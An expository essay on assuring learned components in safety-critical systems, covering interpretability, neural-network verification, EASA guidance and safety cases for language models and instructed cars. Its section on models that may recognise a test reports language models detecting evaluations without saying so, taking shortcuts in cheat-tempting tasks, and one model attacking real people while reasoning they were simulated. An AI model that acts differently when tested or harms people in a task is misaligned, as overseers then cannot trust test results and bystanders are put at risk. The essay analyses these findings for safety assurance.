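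For the two disrupted steps, they advise putting the learned component behind a strongly assured guard or running it alongside a diverse second system. They prefer the guard because it is hard to show how much the second system helps. But a guard against missed pedestrians, like the emergency brake, would need much of the same perception as the learned component.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what engineers have measured from what they want to conclude, and better techniques would need better theories to connect the two. A tester who finds no gaps in structural coverage can conclude that a program has no unreachable code, because a theory justifies that inference. If a detector found 97% of the signs in a set of images, no comparable theory lets engineers conclude that it will find 95% on the road, except under sampling conditions they can seldom verify. Making the argument explicit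 shows that the theory is missing but does not supply it.

The case for explicit argument also lacks evidence about accidents. Paterson and colleagues point out that safety cases are used in nuclear power, railways and defence, and that they have a place in standards. This shows that industries accept safety cases, but not that safety cases prevent accidents. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, note that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, so the lists lack this evidence too.

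Aviation's lists have a good record for conventional code, so it would be rash to replace them there with arguments that depend on a reviewer's skill. Since the lists have no such record for neural networks, it is sensible to divide the work as Paul and colleagues do, using existing standards for the conventional parts and an explicit argument for the network.

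## Whether interpretability could restore traceability

An argument about a neural network would be much stronger if engineers could look inside it and see why it gives the right answers. Interpretability researchers are trying to make this possible by finding out what the parts of a trained network represent and compute. If they succeed, engineers could perhaps link each requirement to the parts of the network that implement it, as they do for conventional software. That would remove one of the main reasons for treating learned components differently.

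### What a substitute would have to do

NASA explains in its software engineering handbook that traceability exposes mistakes in both directions. Engineers can follow links down from the design to find elements that the code does not fulfil, or up from the code to find code that belongs to no design element, which means that the program does something nobody asked for. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski adds that testers must show that software is necessary as well as sufficient and correct, to establish that it has no unintended functionality.

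Tracing upward, from code to requirements, is harder to replace. Testers don't need to see any code to check whether a speed limiter cuts the engine's torque. But they will not think to test for a leftover demonstration mode that switches the limiter off, whereas a reviewer who has to account for every line will find it.

DO-178C does not spell out this reasoning. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's implicit argument in *Explicate '78* and observed that it is hard to discern why its evidence supports its conclusions. The following tests for an interpretability method are therefore inferred from what traceability achieves.

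| Test | What the method must do | How the limiter's code compares |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Account for all of the network's behaviour | Reviewers can read every line |
| Faithfulness | Describe the computation that really produces the output | The computer runs a translation of the lines that reviewers read |
| Stability | Stay valid after retraining, or show what has changed | Comparing two versions gives a list of changed lines |
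| Exclusion | Rule out harmful functions that no requirement calls for | A line without a requirement stands out |

Large programs do not pass these tests perfectly either, since reviewers overlook things.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, marks the pixels that most influenced a network's output. In the simplest kind, software calculates how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the output, and colours the pixel accordingly. If the map's brightest spots lie on a pedestrian's legs, an engineer may conclude that the detector recognises people by their legs.

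The small alarm network with two speed sensors shows how a heatmap can mislead. The network should sound an alarm when the readings differ by more than 5 km/h, but the faulty version stays silent whenever the second reading is higher. As long as the readings differ, a slight change in either changes the output by the same amount in both versions, though possibly in opposite directions. A heatmap that shows only the size of each reading's influence is therefore identical for both versions.

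Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmaps. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same heatmaps after the upper layers had been randomised. The heatmaps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM changed. A method must pass this check to be faithful, but passing is not sufficient, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still misrepresent the computation.

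Heatmaps do much worse on completeness. The stop-sign detector had 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage. An engineer who examined one heatmap for each would have explanations for only those 1,728 images. The explanations would show where the important pixels are, but not what the network does with them. After retraining, the engineer could compare new heatmaps with the old ones and notice that the detector now relies on something else, but only in the images compared. The heatmaps would not reveal an unwanted function that none of the images triggers.

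### Rules extracted from neurons

NASA and its research partners built a tool called Prophecy that extracts rules from a neural network. *AI/ML Assurance* (Brat, Ellis and Brandt) uses it as an example of how NASA tries to break a complex network down into simple rules that engineers can analyse. As Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) explain in *Prophecy*, the tool runs the network on many inputs and records the neurons' values at a chosen layer, or just whether each neuron is on or off. A standard algorithm then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's output from those values. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if this neuron is on and that one is off, the output is class 1". Engineers can test a rule on new data or use a verification program called Marabou to try to prove it.

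On the correct alarm network, a tool like this should find that the alarm sounds if the first or second hidden neuron exceeds 5 and otherwise stays silent. On the faulty network, the rule for the second neuron would be missing. A reviewer would spot that at once, because the second neuron holds the amount by which the second reading exceeds the first. These rules would account for everything the network does, and each would correspond to part of the requirement. This would provide full traceability, but it depends on knowing what the neurons mean.

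Gopinath and colleagues report results for a small network that classifies handwritten digits and for CLIP, a much larger OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In their study, CLIP's task was to distinguish cars from trucks.

| Rule predicts that | Share of such test cases it covers | How often it is right when it applies | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit network correctly recognises a 2 | 18% | 95% | Excludes six of the nine other digits, after 20 minutes |
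| The digit network correctly recognises a 5 | 78% | 100% | Complete, after 15 seconds |
| CLIP classifies the vehicle correctly | 69% | 67% | None reported |

A digit can have several rules, which together cover more than these figures. Still, the rule for the 5 is less impressive than it looks. It requires neuron 5 in the network's last layer to be above about 2,200 and sets upper limits for the other nine neurons. If each neuron holds the score for one digit, as seems likely with ten neurons and ten digits, the rule means little more than "the network chooses 5 when 5 has a high score and the others do not". The rule for the 2 concerns an earlier layer, where an explanation would be more informative, but its proof was only partial.

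Engineers also have to check what a completed proof covers. If Marabou cannot prove a rule for the whole region that the examples span, Prophecy narrows the region and tries again. By the last round, the region has shrunk to a single example, for which the proof always succeeds.

On new images, the rule for CLIP predicts correct classifications no better than picking images at random, although Gopinath and colleagues see potential in it. Their percentages imply a test set of 100 images that CLIP classified correctly and 49 that it got wrong. The rule selects 103 of these images, and CLIP is right on 69 of them, or 67%, the same as its accuracy on the whole test set. The rule uses six values from a layer with 263,168 and was learned from about 350 images. With so many values to choose from, a decision tree can easily find a pattern that fits its examples by chance.

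Rules about particular neurons do not hold after retraining either. If the alarm network's two hidden neurons swapped places, along with their weights, the network would behave the same, but every rule would refer to the wrong neuron. Engineers would have to extract the rules again. If extraction is automatic, this is tolerable, just as programmers accept that a compiler may rearrange the machine code. But someone must still work out again what the neurons mean.

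One use of Prophecy comes close to restoring the link between requirements and weights. Suppose engineers want to prove that a collision-avoidance network turns the aircraft whenever an intruder is close. They can look for a pattern of neurons in a middle layer that guarantees a turn, then prove separately that every close intruder produces the pattern. The pattern serves as an intermediate requirement, which trained networks otherwise lack. But because engineers derive it from the finished network, it can help them prove a requirement they already have, not find out whether the network also does something else.

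### Features and circuits

Single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, so rules stated in terms of neurons can be unreadable. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activity of the first as "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something people recognise. Tracing how features activate one another yields a circuit, a kind of wiring diagram for one behaviour.

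The best-known recent studies are about language models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. An intervention like this is much better evidence of faithfulness than a heatmap, because it tests a prediction about what the network will do.

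The weak point is coverage, since Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested a replacement model that uses features in place of a small language model's own components. The replacement's most likely next word matched the original's for about half of a varied set of prompts. For the other half, the features described a model that behaves differently from the one in use. The researchers add correction terms to make the two models agree on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms, so an unwanted function could go unnoticed in them.

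Training a readable network may be easier than explaining an unreadable one. In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a small language model's weights to be zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. They checked each circuit by switching off everything outside it. This work is the closest that feature and circuit research comes to code that engineers can review. However, the tasks are tiny, and such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability.

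A pedestrian detector does far less than a language model, so researchers may be able to explain a larger share of its behaviour. They would still need to explain nearly all of it. If they could explain 99% of a detector's answers, the unexplained 1% would be far too many for a function that is allowed to miss only one pedestrian in 10,000.

### Proof without explanation

Formal verification can check a network's behavior without anyone knowing what its neurons represent. Engineers state a property, and a program tries to prove from the network's weights that the property holds for every input in a given range.

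Suppose the alarm network's first reading lies between 40 and 60 km/h and its second between 50 and 70, and engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 30. A verifier first calculates the range of each neuron. The first hidden neuron, the amount by which the first reading exceeds the second, can be at most 10. The second can be at most 30. Adding these limits gives 40, which is too high to prove the property. But both neurons can't be above zero at once, so the verifier splits the problem:

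- If the first reading is higher, the second neuron is zero and the output is at most 10.
- If the second reading is higher, the first neuron is zero and the output is at most 30.

The property holds in both cases, so the verifier has proved it. If the property had failed, the verifier could have produced an input that violates it, which engineers could run through the network themselves.

Large networks are difficult to verify because there are so many cases to check. Each neuron of this type can be on or off, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating tighter ranges and splitting into cases only where necessary.

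Cofer and two colleagues used Marabou in this way to analyse Boeing's collision-avoidance network. They confirmed one property and found one unintended behaviour, a failure to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. They could tell that this behaviour was unacceptable without knowing why it occurred, though an explanation might have helped them correct it.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) checked networks trained on a made-up avoidance policy and found thousands of situations in which the networks gave unsafe advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combined limits on the networks' outputs with limits on how the aircraft can move to prove that some networks inspired by the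 same family of systems were safe. When the aircraft were allowed to move less predictably, unsafe encounters could occur again.

### How large a network can be

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems on which seven verification tools competed. Some of these problems show what researchers now attempt.

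| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice over a range of positions and speeds |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate stays within an expected range |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same class if each value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | Same class after changes to one pixel, several or all |

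These are sizes of problems that researchers set, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but a property that lets only one pixel vary covers a very small set of images. The vision transformers are small because their designers cut the number of layers to make verification possible. The two networks classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, so nobody would want them in a car. (A seventh competition was due in Lisbon in July 2026, according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, so tools may have improved since.)

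Verifiers are complicated programs and can be wrong. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one, and some benchmarks exist only to test the verifiers. An applicant who relied on a verifier's proof would have to show that the verifier is trustworthy, as they would for a code generator.

Perception networks are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because someone has to write the property to be verified. For ACAS Xu, one well-known property covers an intruder that is more than 55,947 feet away and much slower than the drone. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that writing such a property takes an expert in collision avoidance, who might still miss some corner cases. A pedestrian detector has no such specification. Engineers can prove that small changes to a particular image do not alter the detector's answer,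 but the proof does not cover pedestrians who look different.

Kaulen and colleagues include a way around this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Researchers put an image generator in front of the steering network and verify the two together. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers that control the surroundings in the image, so engineers can state a property for a range of positions. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so engineers have to show by other means that real taxiways look similar enough.

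Formal verification passes the faithfulness test, and engineers can rerun the proofs after retraining. It can also rule out an unwanted function, but only if someone has thought of it. With traceability, engineers also find functions that nobody had thought of, because they work through the code.

### What EASA asks for

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA considers explainability impractical without the confidence in a system's performance that learning assurance provides, so it does not expect explanations to replace learning assurance. It also concedes that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design sufficiently transparent.

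The objectives for explainability during development are quite open. Applicants have to identify who besides the end users needs explanations, such as engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. They then establish what each group needs and document methods that provide it, as the objectives require. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the "absence of unintended behaviours".

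Upward tracing achieves that last goal for code. EASA mentions methods such as heatmaps, pictures of what a network's filters respond to, and images that activate a neuron most strongly, but these cannot achieve it for a network because they cover only selected examples. EASA presents them only as illustrations and expects better techniques to emerge from research. Until then, an applicant can satisfy the wording by documenting a method without showing that unintended behaviour is absent.

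EASA also lists several monitoring objectives under explainability. The system must indicate the level of confidence in its output, check that its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits, and record the results. Engineers know how to build such checks, which help even if no one understands the network.

EASA has not since promised to restore traceability. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA writes that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level of design to the next, as conventional development does. It describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. An applicant could provide this information without linking any weight to a requirement.

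### Partial explanations and the case against tracing

An incomplete explanation can still reveal a fault. In the story of the network that learned to recognise sunny days instead of tanks, a heatmap centred on the sky would have exposed the mistake. One such finding is enough to reject a network, and developers can also use it to decide what data to collect. If they found that a pedestrian detector relies heavily on a feature for legs, they would know to add images of people in wheelchairs or behind parked cars.

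This may be the most valuable use of interpretability, because features come from the network and may point to a condition missing from the experts' lists. Gopinath and colleagues also propose rules about recognisable features as a link to high-level requirements, and engineers could use these rules for testing and debugging. To measure the benefit, two teams could look for planted faults in the same detector, one with interpretability tools and the other spending the same hours on ordinary tests.

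Cofer thinks that tracing is the wrong goal. One of his slides reads "Traceability objectives are irrelevant". His reason is that neither a network's neurons and weights nor the lines of code that run it represent design choices that anyone could trace to a requirement. He would instead ask how to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. For networks with a few numerical inputs, engineers can show this by formal proof or dense testing. Explaining what the neurons in an ACAS Xu network do would add nothing to comparing the network's outputs with every entry in the table.

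Cofer is right about networks like these. Traceability is a way to find missing and unwanted functions, so engineers who can find them another way don't need it. But he also says that vision networks cannot yet meet the most demanding objectives, and none of his substitutes for traceability covers more than a small part of the possible images. If engineers dropped traceability for vision networks, they would have no way to find a function that nobody suspected. Developers of a pedestrian detector can therefore use interpretability to search for faults and report what they find, but if they find none, a reviewer should not accept that as a reason to test less.

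## General-purpose models as components

A pedestrian detector does one job, and its developers choose its training data for that job. Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and people then use the same model to translate, write programs or answer medical questions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and outputs movement commands, such as a car's steering and speed. An agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks that take many steps, with tools such as a web browser. Some conclusions about small frozen networks still hold for these models, but others depend on the component having one narrow job.

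### What changes

Freezing still works for language models. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, but developers can make it always pick the most likely one, which makes its answers about as repeatable as a detector's. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that generative and agentic AI disrupts nearly all the premises of a classical safety case, including the premise that the same input produces the same output. Engineers can largely restore that premise, but the others are harder to restore.

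For a stop-sign detector, engineers can write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which it must work, such as fog, glare and damaged signs. A car that accepts spoken instructions also has to cope with whatever a passenger may ask. Obeying a request to overtake is harmless on an empty road but may kill a cyclist on a narrow one. Engineers have no similar short list of conditions to help them choose which requests to test, although having a very large number of possible inputs is not a new problem.

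Open-ended outputs are also hard to grade. A tester can check a detector's answer against a label, but a long answer or a series of actions may be acceptable in many forms. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often fall back on arguing that the system is no worse than the people or programs it replaces, even though nobody certified those people or programs. Waymo's crash record is also compared with that of human drivers, so this kind of argument is reasonable. But it needs a well-measured baseline, and few tasks have one as good as fatal crashes per mile.

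Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a proprietary model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the version it assured. A car maker can avoid this by storing a fixed copy of a model whose weights are public, but it still has no control over the training data, for which European learning assurance sets requirements. A company that buys a model trained on much of the internet can hardly show that its test cases were absent from the training data. It also usually cannot tell a regulator where the data came from, whereas Collins did.

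### A component that may recognise a test

Calculating a failure rate from test results assumes that a component behaves the same way in tests as in use. Conventional software has violated this assumption, as when Volkswagen's diesel engines ran software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. But people wrote those rules on purpose, and investigators could look for them in the code. A language model may act differently in tests because of something it learned in training that no developer intended and no reviewer can read.

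Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for such a distinction inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal values as input, could distinguish real evaluation prompts from prompts in ordinary use, and they classified current safety tests as tests. This shows that the model contains the information, but not that its behaviour depends on it. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from recognising almost no tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

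Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test is not enough, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute (AISI) results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

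The newest figure is higher: in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports this in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), citing AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true.

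How far recognition distorts a test depends on what happens in ordinary use as well. Take the worst case, a model that never makes a dangerous mistake when it treats the situation as a test, and makes them at a constant rate otherwise. If it treats a share r of tests as tests, and mistakes a share f of real uses for tests, then

failure rate in use / failure rate in tests = (1 − f) / (1 − r)

With r at 80% and f at zero, the true rate is five times the measured one, so testers would need 150,000 tests without a failure, instead of 30,000, to support a limit of one failure in 10,000. With r at 100%, no number of tests would be enough. But if the model is as suspicious in real use as it is under test, the measured rate is accurate. A high figure like AISI's is therefore alarming only if the model is less suspicious in real use.

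It also matters whether recognizing a test changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators reviewed transcripts with interpretability tools. In 43% of the transcripts, they connected the model's internal treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. A safety engineer would need that estimate to correct the test result.

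Studies of whether models behave differently in tests than in real use have had mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests overstated how dangerous they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

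A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The blogger calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which is closer to naming the objective than to simply announcing a test.

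Either way, engineers cannot apply a standard correction, because the gap between behavior in tests and in real use varies with the model and perhaps with the test. They can measure the gap by comparing the two, as OpenAI has begun to do. This is reasonable for an office agent, but for a braking system it would mean collecting the decisive evidence from cars already on the road.

A model can also make the opposite mistake of treating real targets as simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,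 that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. This is a sound rule for interpreting failed tests, but it doesn't establish how much a passed test is worth. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, worries most about passed tests, since a model capable of deception might appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently afterwards.

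### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic, which develops such models, offers an argument in place of a failure rate in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The chapter on misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, rests on eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. Two of them resemble claims in conventional assurance. One is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which is as hard to support as the claim that a list of road conditions is complete. The other, part of the case against hidden misalignment, appeals to experience with earlier Anthropic models. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to arguing from past projects applies here with some force, because Anthropic itself acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than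 it believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

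Engineers can legitimately argue that a component is safe because it is too limited to cause harm, as they do when they point out that a small motor cannot crush a hand. But a model, unlike a motor, can become more capable with the next release. By mid-November, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of Mythos 5.2, and the August argument about Mythos 5 does not automatically cover that version.

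Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, but they had given it the right to veto publication, which an aircraft maker does not have over its regulator's findings.

### Shaw's single framework and Koopman's broken V

Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a July 2026 conference keynote that generative AI rests on statistics instead of logic, so engineers can make only probabilistic claims about its results (Shaw, 2026, *Correctness, confidence, and context*). Engineers already deal with chance, for example in the physical parts of embedded systems, but she considers generative AI's statistical basis different in kind and unable to support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs.

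On this point she cites Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600. By her account, he argued in an April 2026 seminar that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. If a component's behaviour is only likely, the V-model's levels of specification and checking no longer fit together.

Koopman's conclusion is stronger than the reason given for it. A pump with a known failure rate is also probabilistic, yet it fits into the V model, as do the learned ACAS Xu networks with their table. The V model breaks down at a level with no specification to check against. For a pedestrian detector that level is near the bottom, but for a general-purpose model it comes as soon as the system requirement reaches the supplier, who built the model without that requirement or any other from the car industry. Koopman's argument therefore applies better to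 bought-in language models than to machine learning as a whole.

Shaw does not conclude that AI needs a discipline of its own. In her view, conventional engineers seldom prove programs correct either; they work until the result is good enough for its purpose, and they neglect parts of it. Her example is from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that disabled 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its code months earlier, but the file was only data. Network weights are also data, so the example applies to them too.

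She proposes replacing the complete, fixed specification with a growing set of "credentials". Each credential records a property, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. For a language model that turns a passenger's spoken request into a command for the car, some credentials might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Property | Value | Credibility | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
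| Requests turned into the right command | At least 99.9% | Not applicable | Requirement |
| Requests turned into the right command | 99.95% | High | Test on recorded requests |
| Requests turned into the right command | 99.5% | Low | Complaints from passengers |
| Response time | Under 1 second | High | Measurement in the car |

Engineers would consult a "field guide" that lists the cost, coverage and rigour of each assurance method, and choose the cheapest combination that gives enough confidence. The guide could include code review, proof and statistical tests, so AI would be treated like every other technique.

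The field guide does not exist, and Shaw presents it as an open problem. Her scheme would usefully show the conflict between the second and third rows, but it has no rule for resolving that conflict. An aviation safety analysis also requires a failure probability, which nobody can calculate from "high" and "low". Much of the keynote is about AI that writes software, and people can still inspect that software. Even so, Shaw gives the most considered version of the middle position, which is that new technology "doesn't necessarily invalidate old theory, though it may require adaptation".

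### Safety cases for language models and instructed cars

In 2026, Lee and colleagues adapted safety cases by keeping the familiar structure of claims, arguments and evidence and adding reusable patterns for situations where the classical assumptions fail.

| Classical premise | Situation with general-purpose models | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers define what the system can do | They discover its capabilities after training | Evaluation and stress testing keep reshaping the claims |
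| Each test has a right answer | Often there is none | Argue from the added risk compared with an existing system |
| The assured version stays fixed | Updates and fine-tuning change it | Revise the case with every update |
| Fixed requirements settle acceptance | Acceptable risk is hard to define | State a risk threshold and decide by it |

The third adaptation departs most from current practice. A conventional safety case also needs revision after a design change, but Lee and colleagues want theirs linked to live measurements. This helps only if a bad measurement leads to action, such as withdrawing the system, and arrives before the harm. Their example is a government system that evaluates tenders, where an error could lose a company a contract but would not injure anybody.

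In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) study SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images, follows instructions and comments on its own driving. Following instructions can be physically dangerous, since a passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues start from the car industry's usual hazard analysis and combine the system's functions, including rejecting dangerous instructions, with nine driving situations such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They then add "safe events", the expected outcomes when the car follows a harmless instruction. From this analysis they develop two argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

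Safe events get no risk assessment, on the ground that they involve no hazard. This overlooks the harm of wrongly refusing a safe instruction. If a passenger sees smoke and tells the car to stop, it is dangerous for the car to keep driving. Leveson's method would have caught this without an extension because it also covers missing commands. In the SimLingo case, part of the reason for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the driving simulator.

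Yu and colleagues emphasise that whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the street at that moment, so the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions assumes that it perceives the street correctly. Their safety case includes this claim about perception too, and the templates make it no easier to support than it was for the pedestrian detector. They argue only for operation in a simulator and leave ambiguous and malicious instructions to later work. The study shows that existing notation and hazard analysis can describe an instructed car, but it does not show that such a car is safe.

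### Confining the model to a bounded role

A defender of existing practice can reply that nobody has to assure a general-purpose model in general. Engineers assure a function in a system, and they can make that function as narrow as they like. The model that interprets a passenger's requests might be allowed to output only items from a fixed list, each of which a conventional program checks before anything happens. (The example is invented.)

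| Output | Worst result if it is wrong | Conventional check |
|---|---|---|
| Set the cabin temperature | Discomfort | Accept only 16 to 28 °C |
| Change the destination | A wasted journey | Ask the passenger to confirm |
| Request a stop | An unnecessary stop | The driving system decides where and when to stop |
| Anything else | None | Discard it |

Confining the model this way restores much of what was missing. The model has few possible outputs, testers can mark each one right or wrong, and keeping a frozen copy in the car solves the problem of updates. The origin of the training data matters less, because the safety argument hardly depends on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to put a learned component behind a strongly assured guard applies without change. Confinement should also make tests harder for the model to recognise, because it receives only one sentence, and testers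 can replay sentences that real passengers have spoken. An agent sees files, names and web pages that may look staged.

The reply succeeds for roles like this one, but it depends on limiting the possible harm as well as the format of the output. SimLingo's driving outputs are also bounded, since a car can only steer, accelerate and brake within limits. Yet almost any steering angle can be right on one road and fatal on another, so a monitor would have the same problem as one for missed pedestrians. Limiting a driving model to a fixed set of manoeuvres would not solve this. The list of outputs above works because none of them can injure anyone as long as the conventional checks and the driving system work correctly.

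Safer roles make less use of the general abilities the model was bought for. This creates pressure to widen the role, and Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities. She wants the required confidence to rise with the consequences of failure and the degree of automation. If the car maker later lets the same model choose where to stop, its engineers must assure a new function, even though the model's weights have not changed.
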